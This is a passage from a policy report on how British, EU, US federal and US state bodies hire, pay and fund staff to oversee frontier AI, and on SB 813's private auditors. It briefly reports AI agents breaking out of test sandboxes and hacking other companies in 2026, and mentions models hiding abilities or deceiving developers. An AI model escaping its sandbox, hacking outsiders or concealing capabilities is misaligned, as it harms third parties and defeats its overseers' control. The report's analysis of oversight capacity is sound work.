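Turnover is a problem even if everyone behaves honestly. If experts stay for two years on average, a team of 25 has to replace 12 or 13 people every year, and each of them needs several months to learn the tests. The CPPA's hiring record suggests that a small agency could manage the paperwork, but finding a dozen more qualified people every year from the same small pool would be harder. The office would also have to document its methods well enough that a new engineer could repeat last year's tests without help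 from staff who have left for companies like OpenAI.

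## How national AI institutes and offices recruited

Britain, the European Union and the US federal government can't match AI companies' pay either, but all three have hired people who can test frontier models. Britain has more than 100 technical staff studying frontier AI. The European Union has at most a few dozen in the unit that supervises the most advanced models, and the United States has a small team with a strong reputation. How fast each team grew and how stable it was depended a lot on its hiring rules and political support.

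| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | US center (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 250 in August 2025 | More than 140 in 2026 | No published figure; probably under 85 |
| Technical staff | About 90 in August 2025, later more than 100 | Most of a safety unit of about 40 | No published figure |
| Advertised pay | £65,000–£145,000 ($88,000–$196,000) | $55,000–$120,000, lightly taxed | $121,000–$195,000 |
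| Budget | About £66 million ($89 million) a year | €46.5 million ($55 million) at the start | $10 million a year, plus a loan in 2025 and 2026 |
| Who can apply | Nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs | EU citizens | US citizens |
| Legal power to demand a model for testing | None | Since August 2, 2026 | None |

The British dollar figures use a rate of $1.35 to the pound.

### Britain: an allowance on top of the salary

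The British government launched the AI Security Institute in 2023 with £100 million. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical, according to *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* by the AI news site Transformer. The institute later reported more than 100 technical staff. Many of the others work on policy, strategy and operations. The technical share is much lower than the 70% to 90% that Stein and colleagues found in aviation and medical devices, probably because the institute also advises ministers and works with other governments. A state office that only tested models would need fewer generalists.

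The institute adds an allowance to its experts' base salaries. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an advertisement for a job at the institute, lists five pay levels. The lowest has a base salary of £35,720 and a "technical talent allowance" of £29,280 to £39,280, totaling £65,000 to £75,000. The highest has a base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230, totaling £145,000. The civil service's standard pay framework for digital staff does not cover these jobs. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, which comes to nearly £20,000 a year at the highest level.

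This only narrows the gap with private pay. The top level is about $196,000, 28% more than the most CalPrivacy offered its research technologist but far below METR's lowest salary of $286,000. OpenAI's London employees earned more than five times as much on average in salary alone. The institute's lowest level pays less than CalPrivacy does. Its record is therefore good evidence that some strong technical people will take a large pay cut to work on AI safety in government.

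The hiring rules also helped. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told Transformer that the government had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so it could act like a startup. But IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, a copy of another of its advertisements, shows that the institute still selects people under Civil Service Commission rules. That job also required a security clearance, for which applicants need at least two years of residence in Britain. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes staff frustration with rigid promotion structures, and a clearance process that can stop experts new to the country from sharing their knowledge in classified settings.

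Well-known researchers joined the institute early. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind and became chief scientist. Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, served as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. In September, the Cabinet Office announced her promotion to vice-chair (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Hires like these probably attract others, since a young researcher may accept a salary of £65,000 to work under someone whose papers they have read.

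The institute's funding has also been steady. Mint's *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion article, says the government gave it £240 million in 2025 and puts its annual budget at about £66 million. In October 2026, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported, the government announced another £120 million, which is nearly two years of the existing budget.

### What the British staff have produced

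A 2026 evaluation by the AI Security Institute shows the level of skill involved. It compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. To measure such a change, staff have to keep their cyber tests up to date, and state examiners would have to do the same.

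Developers' documents are even better evidence, because a company has little reason to credit an outsider with finding vulnerabilities in its product unless they are real. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found.

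But the institute isn't a regulator, and its staff can't force a developer to hand over a model or stop a release. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. Its lack of enforcement powers weakens the comparison with a state agency. A researcher who will take a pay cut to study how models deceive people may not take one to write enforcement files, and companies may cooperate less with an office that can fine them. The EU's experience is therefore closer to what a state would face.

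### The EU AI Office: a regulator that hired slowly

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Critics criticized its pay as too low as soon as it advertised technical jobs in 2024, and that criticism was still fair in autumn 2025, when Transformer found recent advertisements offering $55,000 to $120,000. EU employees pay very little tax, so the salaries are worth more than they look. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, said they would be good in almost any other sector. The Commission's rigid pay scales left the Office little room to offer AI experts more.

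The EU AI Office had recruitment problems besides pay. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office could hire only EU citizens and was under pressure to balance nationalities among the 27 member countries. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI experts was very small and that many of them had moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

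The headcount grew slowly as a result. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the Commission planned to have more than 140 people in the office when it opened in June 2024. In autumn 2025 the office had a little over 125, including 27 technology specialists from two hiring rounds in 2024. It reported more than 140 in 2026, about two years later than planned. Those totals include lawyers, economists and administrators, and some of the units promote European AI instead of regulating it.

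The EU AI Office probably had between 20 and 40 technical people working on the most advanced models when its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. Sources disagree about the size of the safety unit, which does this work. Earlier in the year, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In late July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* counted 36. Some people may have left, or the two counts may include different kinds of staff. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counted 71 people in the safety and compliance units together, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Those posts would bring the two units to about 111 people, well below the 160 supervisory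 staff that one group recommended for 2030, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports.

The office did attract some excellent people at these salaries. Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research organization RAND, was the safety unit's first employee. Simon Möller joined from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the British institute. In 2025, at least two people moved from the Brussels office to the British institute, which paid more.

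Senior jobs took longest to fill. Applications for a lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn. By August 2026 the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser. If this was the same post, the search took between nine and 20 months. California's CPPA took 13 months to find its chief auditor, so its delay looks fairly normal for a public body hiring a specialist leader.

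In its first year of supervising these models, the office mostly reviewed documents. It received information from developers and held what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" about how they assess and reduce risks. According to The Next Web, the office and its outside evaluators struggled to get the access they needed to examine some frontier models directly, including Mythos. When an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and hacked another company in July 2026, European officials learned about it from a company blog post. The office can now demand access, but it gained that power too recently to show how well its staff can use it.

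### The American center: strong staff, weak support

The Biden administration created the American center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

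A month after Trump took office in 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs, which would gut the institute. Fortune (2025) put the planned cuts at up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. Probationary employees are mostly in their first year, so the cuts would hit a new institute harder than an old one. These reports described planned cuts, and the center survived. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and a state would need the same kind of access to examine models directly.

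The center doesn't publish its headcount. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the British institute had more than three times as many staff. If the British institute still had about 250 people, the American center had fewer than 85. The center's staff include Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI and now heads AI safety there. According to Transformer, the team is widely regarded as some of the best technical talent in Washington.

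NIST's center recruited staff on ordinary federal pay. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, an advertisement from December 2025, offered an AI research scientist $120,579 to $195,200 under the official title of IT Specialist, much as CalPrivacy did with its technologist. The think tank IFP estimated that an employee paid $195,200 costs about $350,000 a year with overhead. It argued that senior researchers would need higher pay, which NIST can offer under special federal rules. The center can also bring in guest researchers, and IFP suggests borrowing staff from other agencies for short periods.

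#### Money and leadership

The center had about $15 million in 2026, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. At IFP's cost per person, that would pay for about 43 technical employees if the center spent it on nothing else. The loan covered only the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, and losing $5 million a year would mean about 14 fewer experts. Gates and Szakal (2026) told NIST's advisers in *NIST Budget Update* that the administration had asked Congress to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million for 2027. In November 2026, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* still gave the center's funding as $10 million a year.

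On September 30, the last day of the fiscal year, NIST's *Careers at CAISI* listed six teams, none of which was hiring. NIST gave no reason, but the center may lose a third of its funding, and that risk makes it hard to offer permanent jobs.

Its leadership was even less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the head of NIST took over as acting director. In October, CNA relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). AP reports other departures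 from the center, but nobody has published how many technical staff left.

Officials also reportedly ordered the center to stop releasing its test results. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked the White House in June to let the center publish again. The order may not have covered everything, since the center's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the first reports of the order. Researchers build their careers on published work, so a ban on publishing makes a lower-paid government job much less attractive.

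Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic reports credited several vulnerabilities to the British institute but none to the American center. The center may have reported findings that nobody published, so this doesn't prove that its staff are weaker. But it has less money and fewer people than the British institute, which has also gained more influence in its own government.

### The federal drive to hire AI experts

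The center was a small part of the National AI Talent Surge, which the Biden administration began in 2023 to bring AI experts into federal agencies. The surge had hired 250 people by October 2024 and planned to hire more than 500 others by September 2025, according to Lawfare. Many worked on using AI, for example to cut waiting times at Social Security, so the surge shows more about demand for government AI jobs in general than about hiring people to test frontier models.

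In 2025 TIME reported that the new administration had quickly pushed out most of the experts hired in the surge. Nobody has published an exact count, but if "most" means more than half, fewer than 125 of the 250 remained.

That is much worse than the record for new federal employees overall. The Government Accountability Office found that about 19% of probationary workers at 11 agencies had left, compared with about 15% of all staff, according to E&E News' *Under Trump 2.0, new feds make a quick exit*. Nearly 79% of those who left had resigned or taken a deferred resignation offer, although some of them may have expected to lose their jobs anyway. The AI experts may have done worse because they were closely associated with the previous president.

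Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, told reporters that the turmoil had "unequivocally" not hurt recruitment (Defense One, 2026), though he has an obvious reason to say so. An engineer who left a company job for a government one in 2024 and lost it in 2025 would probably advise friends against making the same move.

States have a similar weakness. California gets a new governor in January 2027, and anyone GovOps hires that year to carry out the auditor laws would spend the first months on probation. But state agencies have some protection that the American center lacks, because California, New York and Illinois have written their agencies' duties into law, and Congress has never done that for the center. A hostile governor could still keep an office understaffed, but couldn't abolish its duties without the legislature.

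### What a state could copy

Britain's allowance is the easiest part to copy, because an agency could keep its existing classification and salary range and add a payment for scarce skills. At the top British level, the allowance is 111% of base salary. If California added the same percentage to the CalPrivacy technologist's range, the job would pay about $240,000 to $323,000, which would overlap with METR's pay. Allowances for 25 experts would cost roughly $3 million to $4 million a year. The legislature would have to fund them, and the state would probably have to negotiate them with unions.

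A state could also hire faster. The EU lost candidates because it kept them waiting for months. To avoid this, a state could get its positions and pay approved before advertising, then hire several people from one round of applications. It could also stop refusing to sponsor visas. Britain was willing to hire most nationalities, which gave it a much bigger pool of candidates than the EU or the US federal government had.

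A research mission costs very little. An agency could let its staff publish test methods and general findings while protecting developers' confidential information. Putting the right to publish into law would make it harder for a later governor to stop publication. An engineer who spends half the week reading incident reports may also stay longer if the other half goes to research.

Getting access to models is harder, though a state could manage it. Britain and the United States get access through voluntary agreements that give developers free expert testing in return. This exchange works only once the agency has experts whose testing developers value, and experts may not join until it has access. Hiring one respected researcher first might solve both problems. A legislature could instead require developers to give access, as the EU now does, but access is of little use to an agency without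 people who can run the tests.

California also has an unusual chance to recruit from the American center, which has an office in San Francisco. The center's staff have tested unreleased models and are all US citizens, so they wouldn't need visas. The top salary in its standard job advertisement is $195,200, its teams aren't hiring, and some of its people have already left. Hiring even five people from the center would give GovOps a much stronger start on its 2028 criteria than training generalists would.

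### What is harder to copy

A state can't give its staff the access to classified information that the national institutes have. The British institute works with the country's national cyber agency, and its previous interim director came from GCHQ, the electronic intelligence service. The American center's agreements allow testing in classified settings. Such access matters most for biological and cyber threats, where the details that show whether a model's advice would work may be classified. State emergency agencies have some employees with federal clearances, but the federal government decides who gets one and what they may see. In June 2026 it gave the job of building classified cyber benchmarks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, so even CAISSI may be left out of some of this work.

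States would also have difficulty matching the prestige of national institutes. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement promises applicants "direct lines to No. 10," the prime minister's office. California can offer similar prestige because many frontier developers are based there and its laws affect them all. Illinois would find it harder to persuade a researcher to leave London or San Francisco for its emergency management agency.

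Money is less of an obstacle for a big state than Britain's spending suggests. Britain spends about $89 million a year, more than four times the CPPA's whole budget and well above the $35 million to $50 million estimated earlier for the middle case of direct examination. But the American center's $10 million is only about half of what California already spends on the CPPA. California could afford a team of that size, and New York could charge developers for one. A smaller state without an industry assessment would probably struggle to pay for one.

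## The first state hiring for frontier AI oversight

New York hired the first full-time employee for its frontier AI office on September 21, 2026, nine months after Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act and about three months before the act takes effect. He is a technology lawyer, and the attorney general's new AI unit is recruiting lawyers too. The state seems to be relying mostly on university researchers for the expertise to test models, but they have no right to see anything AI companies keep private.

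It is much less clear whom California and Illinois have hired. California's first annual incident report isn't due until January 2027, and Illinois's first report on its law isn't due until 2029.

### The DIGIT office and its budget

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with legislative leaders to add an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). On January 13 she announced plans for DIGIT, but National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) notes that she gave no details of its structure or authority. Its planned remit was broad, including social media, chatbots and algorithmic pricing.

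Governor Hochul asked for $21.2 million for DIGIT, and the legislature cut that to $10.4 million. The New York State Senate's *SFY 2026-27 Adopted Budget Report* confirms both figures but gives no reason for the cut. Legislators also rejected Hochul's plan to regulate data brokers, which may explain the cut. If she wanted DIGIT to run that program, frontier AI oversight may have lost little money.

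Even after the cut, $10.4 million is a lot for document review. It is about five times what California's Department of Justice wanted for SB 53 and roughly what the federal testing center gets from Congress. If DIGIT spent it all on staff at $250,000 per position, it could pay for about 41 people.

DIGIT's budget won't all go to staff, because it also has to pay for IT systems, the Ukrainian news site Finance.ua reports. Some employees will presumably also work on chatbots or social media. If half the budget went to staff and half of those people worked on the RAISE Act, about ten people would work on the law. That should be enough for document review, but it is well below the low estimate of 25 for direct examination. As of September, state officials hadn't said how many people DIGIT would eventually employ.

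It is also unclear what DIGIT will pay engineers. It could afford a few at market rates, since four at $400,000 each, including overhead, would cost $1.6 million, or 15% of the budget. The civil service pay range would probably be a bigger obstacle than the total cost.

Large frontier developers will pay for the office's work on the RAISE Act through industry assessments. If eight developers split the entire $10.4 million equally, each would owe $1.3 million a year. The actual bills should be lower, because developers owe only the cost of running the RAISE Act, not DIGIT's other work. DFS already charges banks and insurers for supervising them, so it has experience with this kind of billing.

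DFS can't divide the office's costs among developers until it knows which ones have to pay. In November, the state opened a portal where large frontier developers must register by January 1, 2027. The state can take action against a company that doesn't register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how, according to The Paypers. Until the first payments arrive, the state has to cover the office's costs from other funds.

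### The first full-time employee

Marc Gilman is DIGIT's deputy director for the RAISE Act. He previously ran compliance at Theta Lake, a California AI security company, and he teaches compliance at Fordham's law school (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). This is a good background for document review, because someone who has run a compliance program can probably tell whether a developer's safety framework describes a real program. But Gilman may need an engineer or a biologist to tell him whether the tests behind the framework are any good.

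New York moved faster than the nine months before his appointment suggest. On March 27, Hochul signed the amendments that put the office into law, and the state's fiscal year began on April 1, so the hire came less than six months after DIGIT had a legal basis and a budget year. The CPPA took 11 months from the vote that created it to hire its executive director.

New York also started work without waiting for Gilman. Right after signing the law, Hochul brought together DFS, the state's IT office and its homeland security and emergency division to prepare for it. The local radio station WRFA reported in September that DFS employees with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already on the project, and that more full-time staff would join DIGIT "in the coming weeks and months." DIGIT is a "stand-alone office supported by DFS," as the department's acting superintendent,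 Kaitlin Asrow, told legislators in February, so it could draw on existing staff that a new agency would not have had.

The employees on loan know AI mainly as banks and insurers use it. In her testimony for *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, Asrow (2026) lists three pieces of AI guidance that she developed in 2024, covering insurance underwriting and pricing, customer service at virtual currency companies, and cybersecurity. Only the cybersecurity guidance overlaps much with the threats in the RAISE Act. A person who can spot a discriminatory insurance algorithm may not be able to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

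DFS has expanded specialist teams before. Asrow said it tripled the headcount of its virtual currency team in the four years she led that team, and that its insurance fraud bureau grew by 28% in six months. She gave no starting numbers and was testifying about her department's budget, so these figures deserve some caution. Virtual currency is still a useful comparison, because DFS had to supervise a new and technical industry that could pay its experts well. If DIGIT had ten people on frontier AI in early 2027 and grew as fast as the virtual currency team, it would have about 30 in 2031.

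DIGIT's workload may grow faster than that. Members of the public can report suspected safety incidents to it, and a frightening news story could bring in hundreds of reports in a week, most from people with no inside knowledge. Analysts can sort through those reports, but other work would take engineers. Hochul has said the state could look into requiring a "kill switch" for AI systems, and engineers would have to check that it works. The proposed RAISE Act 2.0 could add further duties.

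### Researchers at Binghamton

New York's plan for technical expertise depends heavily on the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which Hochul launched on November 10 at Binghamton University.

Of the center's $55 million, $30 million is a gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate who co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg. The other $25 million is capital funding from the State University of New York, according to EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*, a copy of the governor's January announcement. Capital funding normally pays for buildings and equipment, so salaries would have to come mostly from the gift unless the center finds other money. Spread over ten years, the gift would pay about 12 people $250,000 a year each.

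That is hard to reconcile with the much larger staff in news reports. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* says 80 researchers will test AI systems there. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* says more than 80 New York scientists will "contribute," which suggests most of them will keep their university jobs. If 80 scientists each worked for the center one day a week, they would equal 16 full-time staff. DIGIT also couldn't order a professor to set aside university work and examine a new model on short notice.

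Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026) names two prominent computer scientists as the center's interim directors: Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, who heads research at Columbia University. They should help recruit younger researchers, as well-known scientists did for the British institute. But both already have demanding jobs, and the center still needs a permanent director. The CPPA and the EU AI Office each took more than nine months to fill a senior specialist post.

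The center should have less trouble getting computing power than a small state agency would, because it will use Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York universities with about $340 million in public money and $160 million in private investment. It will have to share the machines with the consortium's other research.

#### Access to models

The center's biggest limit is access, since it can study only what AI companies disclose publicly, as Engadget points out. Its researchers could test a released product with its safeguards on, but they couldn't see the unreleased version or test it without those safeguards. That is a serious gap in a biological weapons test, because a poor answer from the public product might mean that the model can't explain how to grow a pathogen, or only that a filter blocked the answer.

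Open-weight models are an exception. The center could strip out such a model's safeguards and examine it on Empire AI's computers as thoroughly as a national institute does. It could then use that work to persuade developers of closed models to offer access voluntarily, as they do in Britain.

The center can help with document review much sooner, because developers have to publish their safety frameworks. A biologist at one university and a security researcher at another could each spend a few days on the relevant chapter and tell DIGIT what was missing. They would probably learn more from the confidential summaries of internal-use risk, but the law requires DIGIT to restrict who may read those, so DIGIT would have to decide whether part-time academics qualify.

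Routine examination may also be a poor fit for a research center. The January announcement described a center for foundational research, with particular interest in the public sector's use of AI. Morrisett told CBS News that the center would work on "really hard problems," such as using formal methods (mathematical proofs about how software behaves) to stop AI agents from escaping their sandboxes, the sealed environments where developers test them. States need that research, but academics build careers on new methods, and few will want to repeat existing tests on each new model.

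#### Independence

The center's announced funding includes no fees from the companies it will evaluate, so it has less reason to go easy on them than an auditor who needs their business. Secunda leads the center's donors and also chairs the board of Empire AI, the consortium that supplies the center's computers. These ties need watching, but they would matter mainly if he or another donor had a large stake in a frontier developer.

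The researchers are the bigger risk, because some of the 80 from across the state are likely to have the same ties to AI companies that complicate secondments. If the center barred them from evaluating those companies' models, it would lose some of its best experts for some of its most important evaluations.

### The attorney general's AI unit

DIGIT reviews developers' filings, and the attorney general brings the lawsuits. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET) to lead that work. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) says ASSET appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted only to AI.

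Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, heads the unit, according to *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). Promoting from within avoided a long search and gave the unit a leader who already knows the office. The unit was looking for attorneys in late November, about five weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect. The late hiring probably won't matter much, because the office has other lawyers and a violation in January is unlikely to reach court for months.

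James also wants ASSET to provide technical expertise for investigations across her office, and attorneys can't do that alone. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) says the unit will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, which could lend it technical staff. Those staff probably have experience in privacy and online fraud, which is useful for showing that a company misled its customers but less useful for showing that it misjudged a model's ability to help build a weapon.

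The unit will also have to divide its time between frontier AI and other work. ASSET enforces laws on companion chatbots, AI-generated performers, intimate images and data security, all of which cover many more businesses than the RAISE Act does. Consumers will complain about a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to hurt himself, but hardly anyone outside a frontier developer will notice a misleading risk assessment. The CPPA moved staff from ordinary privacy cases to Delete Act cases when it got too busy, and ASSET could easily end up moving staff off RAISE Act work in the same way. James's office issued an alert in September asking AI workers to report dangerous or illegal activity, which may help, since insiders are the most likely to know about it.

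### California

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so California has the longest experience of receiving frontier AI reports. It is unclear how many jobs the Office of Emergency Services (OES) or the Department of Justice has created or filled for the law, or how those jobs are divided among lawyers, compliance staff and technical examiners. The department requested eight positions in 2025, but they were for an earlier version of the bill. Both agencies could also have given the work to existing employees instead of hiring.

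The number of incident reports should become clearer when OES sends its first annual summary to the legislature. Spangler reports several cases in 2026 of AI agents breaking out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacking other companies. If nobody was hurt, a case like that would probably count as a critical safety incident under SB 53 only if the model had deceived its developer. So even if OES receives very few reports, it would need someone with technical expertise to tell whether little went wrong or developers read the definition narrowly.

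The Government Operations Agency (GovOps) has less time than its legal deadlines suggest. Newsom signed the two auditor laws in September and later that month ordered officials to speed up the new system for independent AI audits and explore further requirements for frontier developers, as Fox-Sowell reports. If GovOps took nine months from signing to make its first full-time hire, as New York did, that person would start in June 2027, leaving less than seven months to finish the criteria for independent verification organizations by January 2028. Newsom's faster schedule would leave even less time. GovOps could save time by lending its own staff to the project before hiring, as DFS did.

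### Illinois

Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's law on July 6, 2026, but it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, so developers have had nothing to file under it yet. At New York's pace, Illinois would make its first full-time hire in April 2027, about three months after incident reports could start arriving.

It is unclear whether Illinois has hired anyone yet. Its fiscal year began on July 1, five days before the law was signed. Unless legislators had already set aside money for the law, the emergency management agency and the attorney general may have to start with their current staff. Those staff can handle disclosure statements, but the audits that start in 2028 will need more expertise, even though the state has only a small role in them.

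### Who New York has hired so far

| New York body | Lawyers | Compliance staff | Technical examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT | Gilman, who also has a compliance background | DFS employees on loan, number unclear | DFS cybersecurity and AI staff on loan; no clear sign that any can test frontier models |
| Attorney general's ASSET unit | Phillips; recruiting more attorneys | Unclear | Possible help from the Bureau of Internet and Technology |
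| Binghamton center | Unclear | Unclear | 80 or more university researchers, probably part-time |

New York began with lawyers, as the CPPA did. That choice is defensible because DIGIT needs rules, a registration system and a way to handle confidential documents before an engineer has much to review, and the law gives it no power to demand a model. But DIGIT could avoid the CPPA's later shortage of technologists by making an engineer one of its next few hires, even if there isn't yet enough full-time work for that person.

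New York's experience is good evidence that a large state can recruit a qualified compliance lawyer for this work within a few months of funding an office. It also suggests that famous academics will lend their names and some of their time to state AI oversight, an advantage that Illinois or California could also seek.

Gilman's hiring provides almost no evidence about whether a state can hire model evaluators. A lawyer with Gilman's experience can choose among many employers, but frontier AI companies don't usually pay compliance lawyers what they pay top machine learning researchers. Nor can anyone judge retention from an employee who started in September. If DIGIT advertises for evaluators in 2027, the number of qualified applicants and the salaries they accept will be much better evidence than anything from its first year.

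Competition for the lawyers may increase too. Thirteen new state attorneys general take office in January 2027, and some campaigned on consumer protection issues such as AI safety, according to Legal 500. If several set up units like ASSET, they will be looking for the same kind of attorney James wants to hire.

Most states would start with less than New York had. In a November survey by a national association of chief information officers, which Fox-Sowell cites, 75% of respondents called insufficient staffing a major challenge in overseeing AI, and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. Those officials mostly manage their own governments' use of AI, which is easier to staff than frontier oversight, so a state that can't fill those jobs is unlikely to find people who can check frontier models.

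## Private auditors in place of state staff

Private auditors could examine frontier models while a smaller state team supervises them. The practical argument for this is that a private firm can offer an AI engineer $400,000 without needing a new civil service classification. If auditors did all the work in the earlier middle case, and the state repeated a tenth of it as a check, the state would need about 14 people instead of 142.

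Delegating audits to private firms reduces the number of experts a state needs much more than the range of expertise. Those 14 people would still have to cover biology, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research. The enacted laws don't set up this arrangement. California makes auditors optional, and Illinois requires developers to hire them, but no Illinois agency supervises those auditors.

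### The theory of delegated regulation

The best-known version of the argument is *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield. In their plan, the government sets the outcomes it wants, licenses several private regulators, and requires AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways to achieve those outcomes. The government monitors the results and revokes the license of any regulator whose clients fall short.

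Replacing state staff with private regulators works best when failures are common enough to count. A government could compare the crash rates of self-driving cars under two private regulators after a year or two. But the state frontier laws target much rarer disasters. A careless regulator and an excellent one could both go ten years without such a disaster. The state would therefore have to judge their methods instead of their results, which requires the kind of experts it hoped to avoid hiring.

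*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which developers could choose oversight by a private body that the government had authorized. In return, they would be protected from tort liability (having to compensate people they harm) when customers misuse their models. The government could authorize any number of these bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

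Ball argues that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly. He also thinks regulators should focus on companies instead of individual models, because developers adjust their models almost every week and models may soon keep learning after release. A private body could follow a developer's safety work all year, which is hard for a state team that examines only major releases. Year-round review would also take more staff than the earlier estimates, which counted two to four major models per developer.

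However, Ball points out that only a few companies build frontier models, so the law can cover them without a large increase in government capacity. That is also a reason for the state to do some of the work itself, since delegating to private auditors would save the state much more work in an industry with thousands of companies.

The liability protection makes a mistake more serious. If a private body certified a developer after a poor review, people harmed by the developer's model could lose their right to compensation. The state would therefore have to be very confident in every body it authorized.

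### How SB 813 changed

Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, although his paper gives only his own views. The bill was originally about how long occupational therapists keep patient records. In 2025 its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced that text with a plan close to Ball's. The version history at CalMatters shows how much of the plan was cut before the bill became law.

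| Version | Who would admit the private bodies | What they would do | What a developer would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Attorney general, for three years at a time | Certify AI models and applications | A defense against injury lawsuits, later reduced to a presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | New commission under GovOps | Certify AI models and applications | No special protection |
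| June 2026 | New commission under the Business and Consumer Services Agency | Assess AI systems against state standards | No special protection |
| Enacted, September 2026 | GovOps | Assess risks with methods they propose themselves | A court may consider the audit, but it doesn't settle the case |

The liability protection changed first. Under the original text, a developer could have used its certificate to defeat an injury claim. Under the next draft, courts would only presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person could try to prove otherwise. By January 2026, the presumption was gone too. That removed the incentive at the center of Ball's plan, so a developer now has much less reason to let an independent verification organization (IVO) look at its models.

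The January version still gave private bodies a lot of power. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, an IVO could have certified models, withdrawn certificates and adopted regulations. The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7. By June, IVOs were specialist auditors who would apply standards written by the commission. The August amendments removed both the commission and its standards.

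Removing the commission saved California the cost of a standards staff but probably made it harder to choose IVOs. With a single state standard, GovOps could have asked whether each applicant was able to apply it. Under the enacted law, each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and GovOps has to judge whether they are any good. If one applicant measures cyber risk with simulated attacks on a company network and another uses short hacking puzzles, someone at GovOps needs to know how much less the puzzles reveal about that risk.

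### What supporters and opponents wanted

Fathom argued that independent bodies could update their oversight as the technology changed, while ordinary regulation stays fixed. It compared them to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, and to LEED, a private rating system for green buildings. Both are good examples of private experts writing useful standards, but weaker evidence that private auditors will apply those standards honestly, since accounting rules didn't stop Enron's auditor from approving misleading accounts.

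Encode AI, an AI safety advocacy group, supported SB 813 on the condition that the legislature could appoint some of the commission's members, because it worried about giving one branch of government too much influence. McNerney agreed to let the Assembly speaker and the Senate Rules Committee each fill a seat, but the commission was later dropped, which made the change moot.

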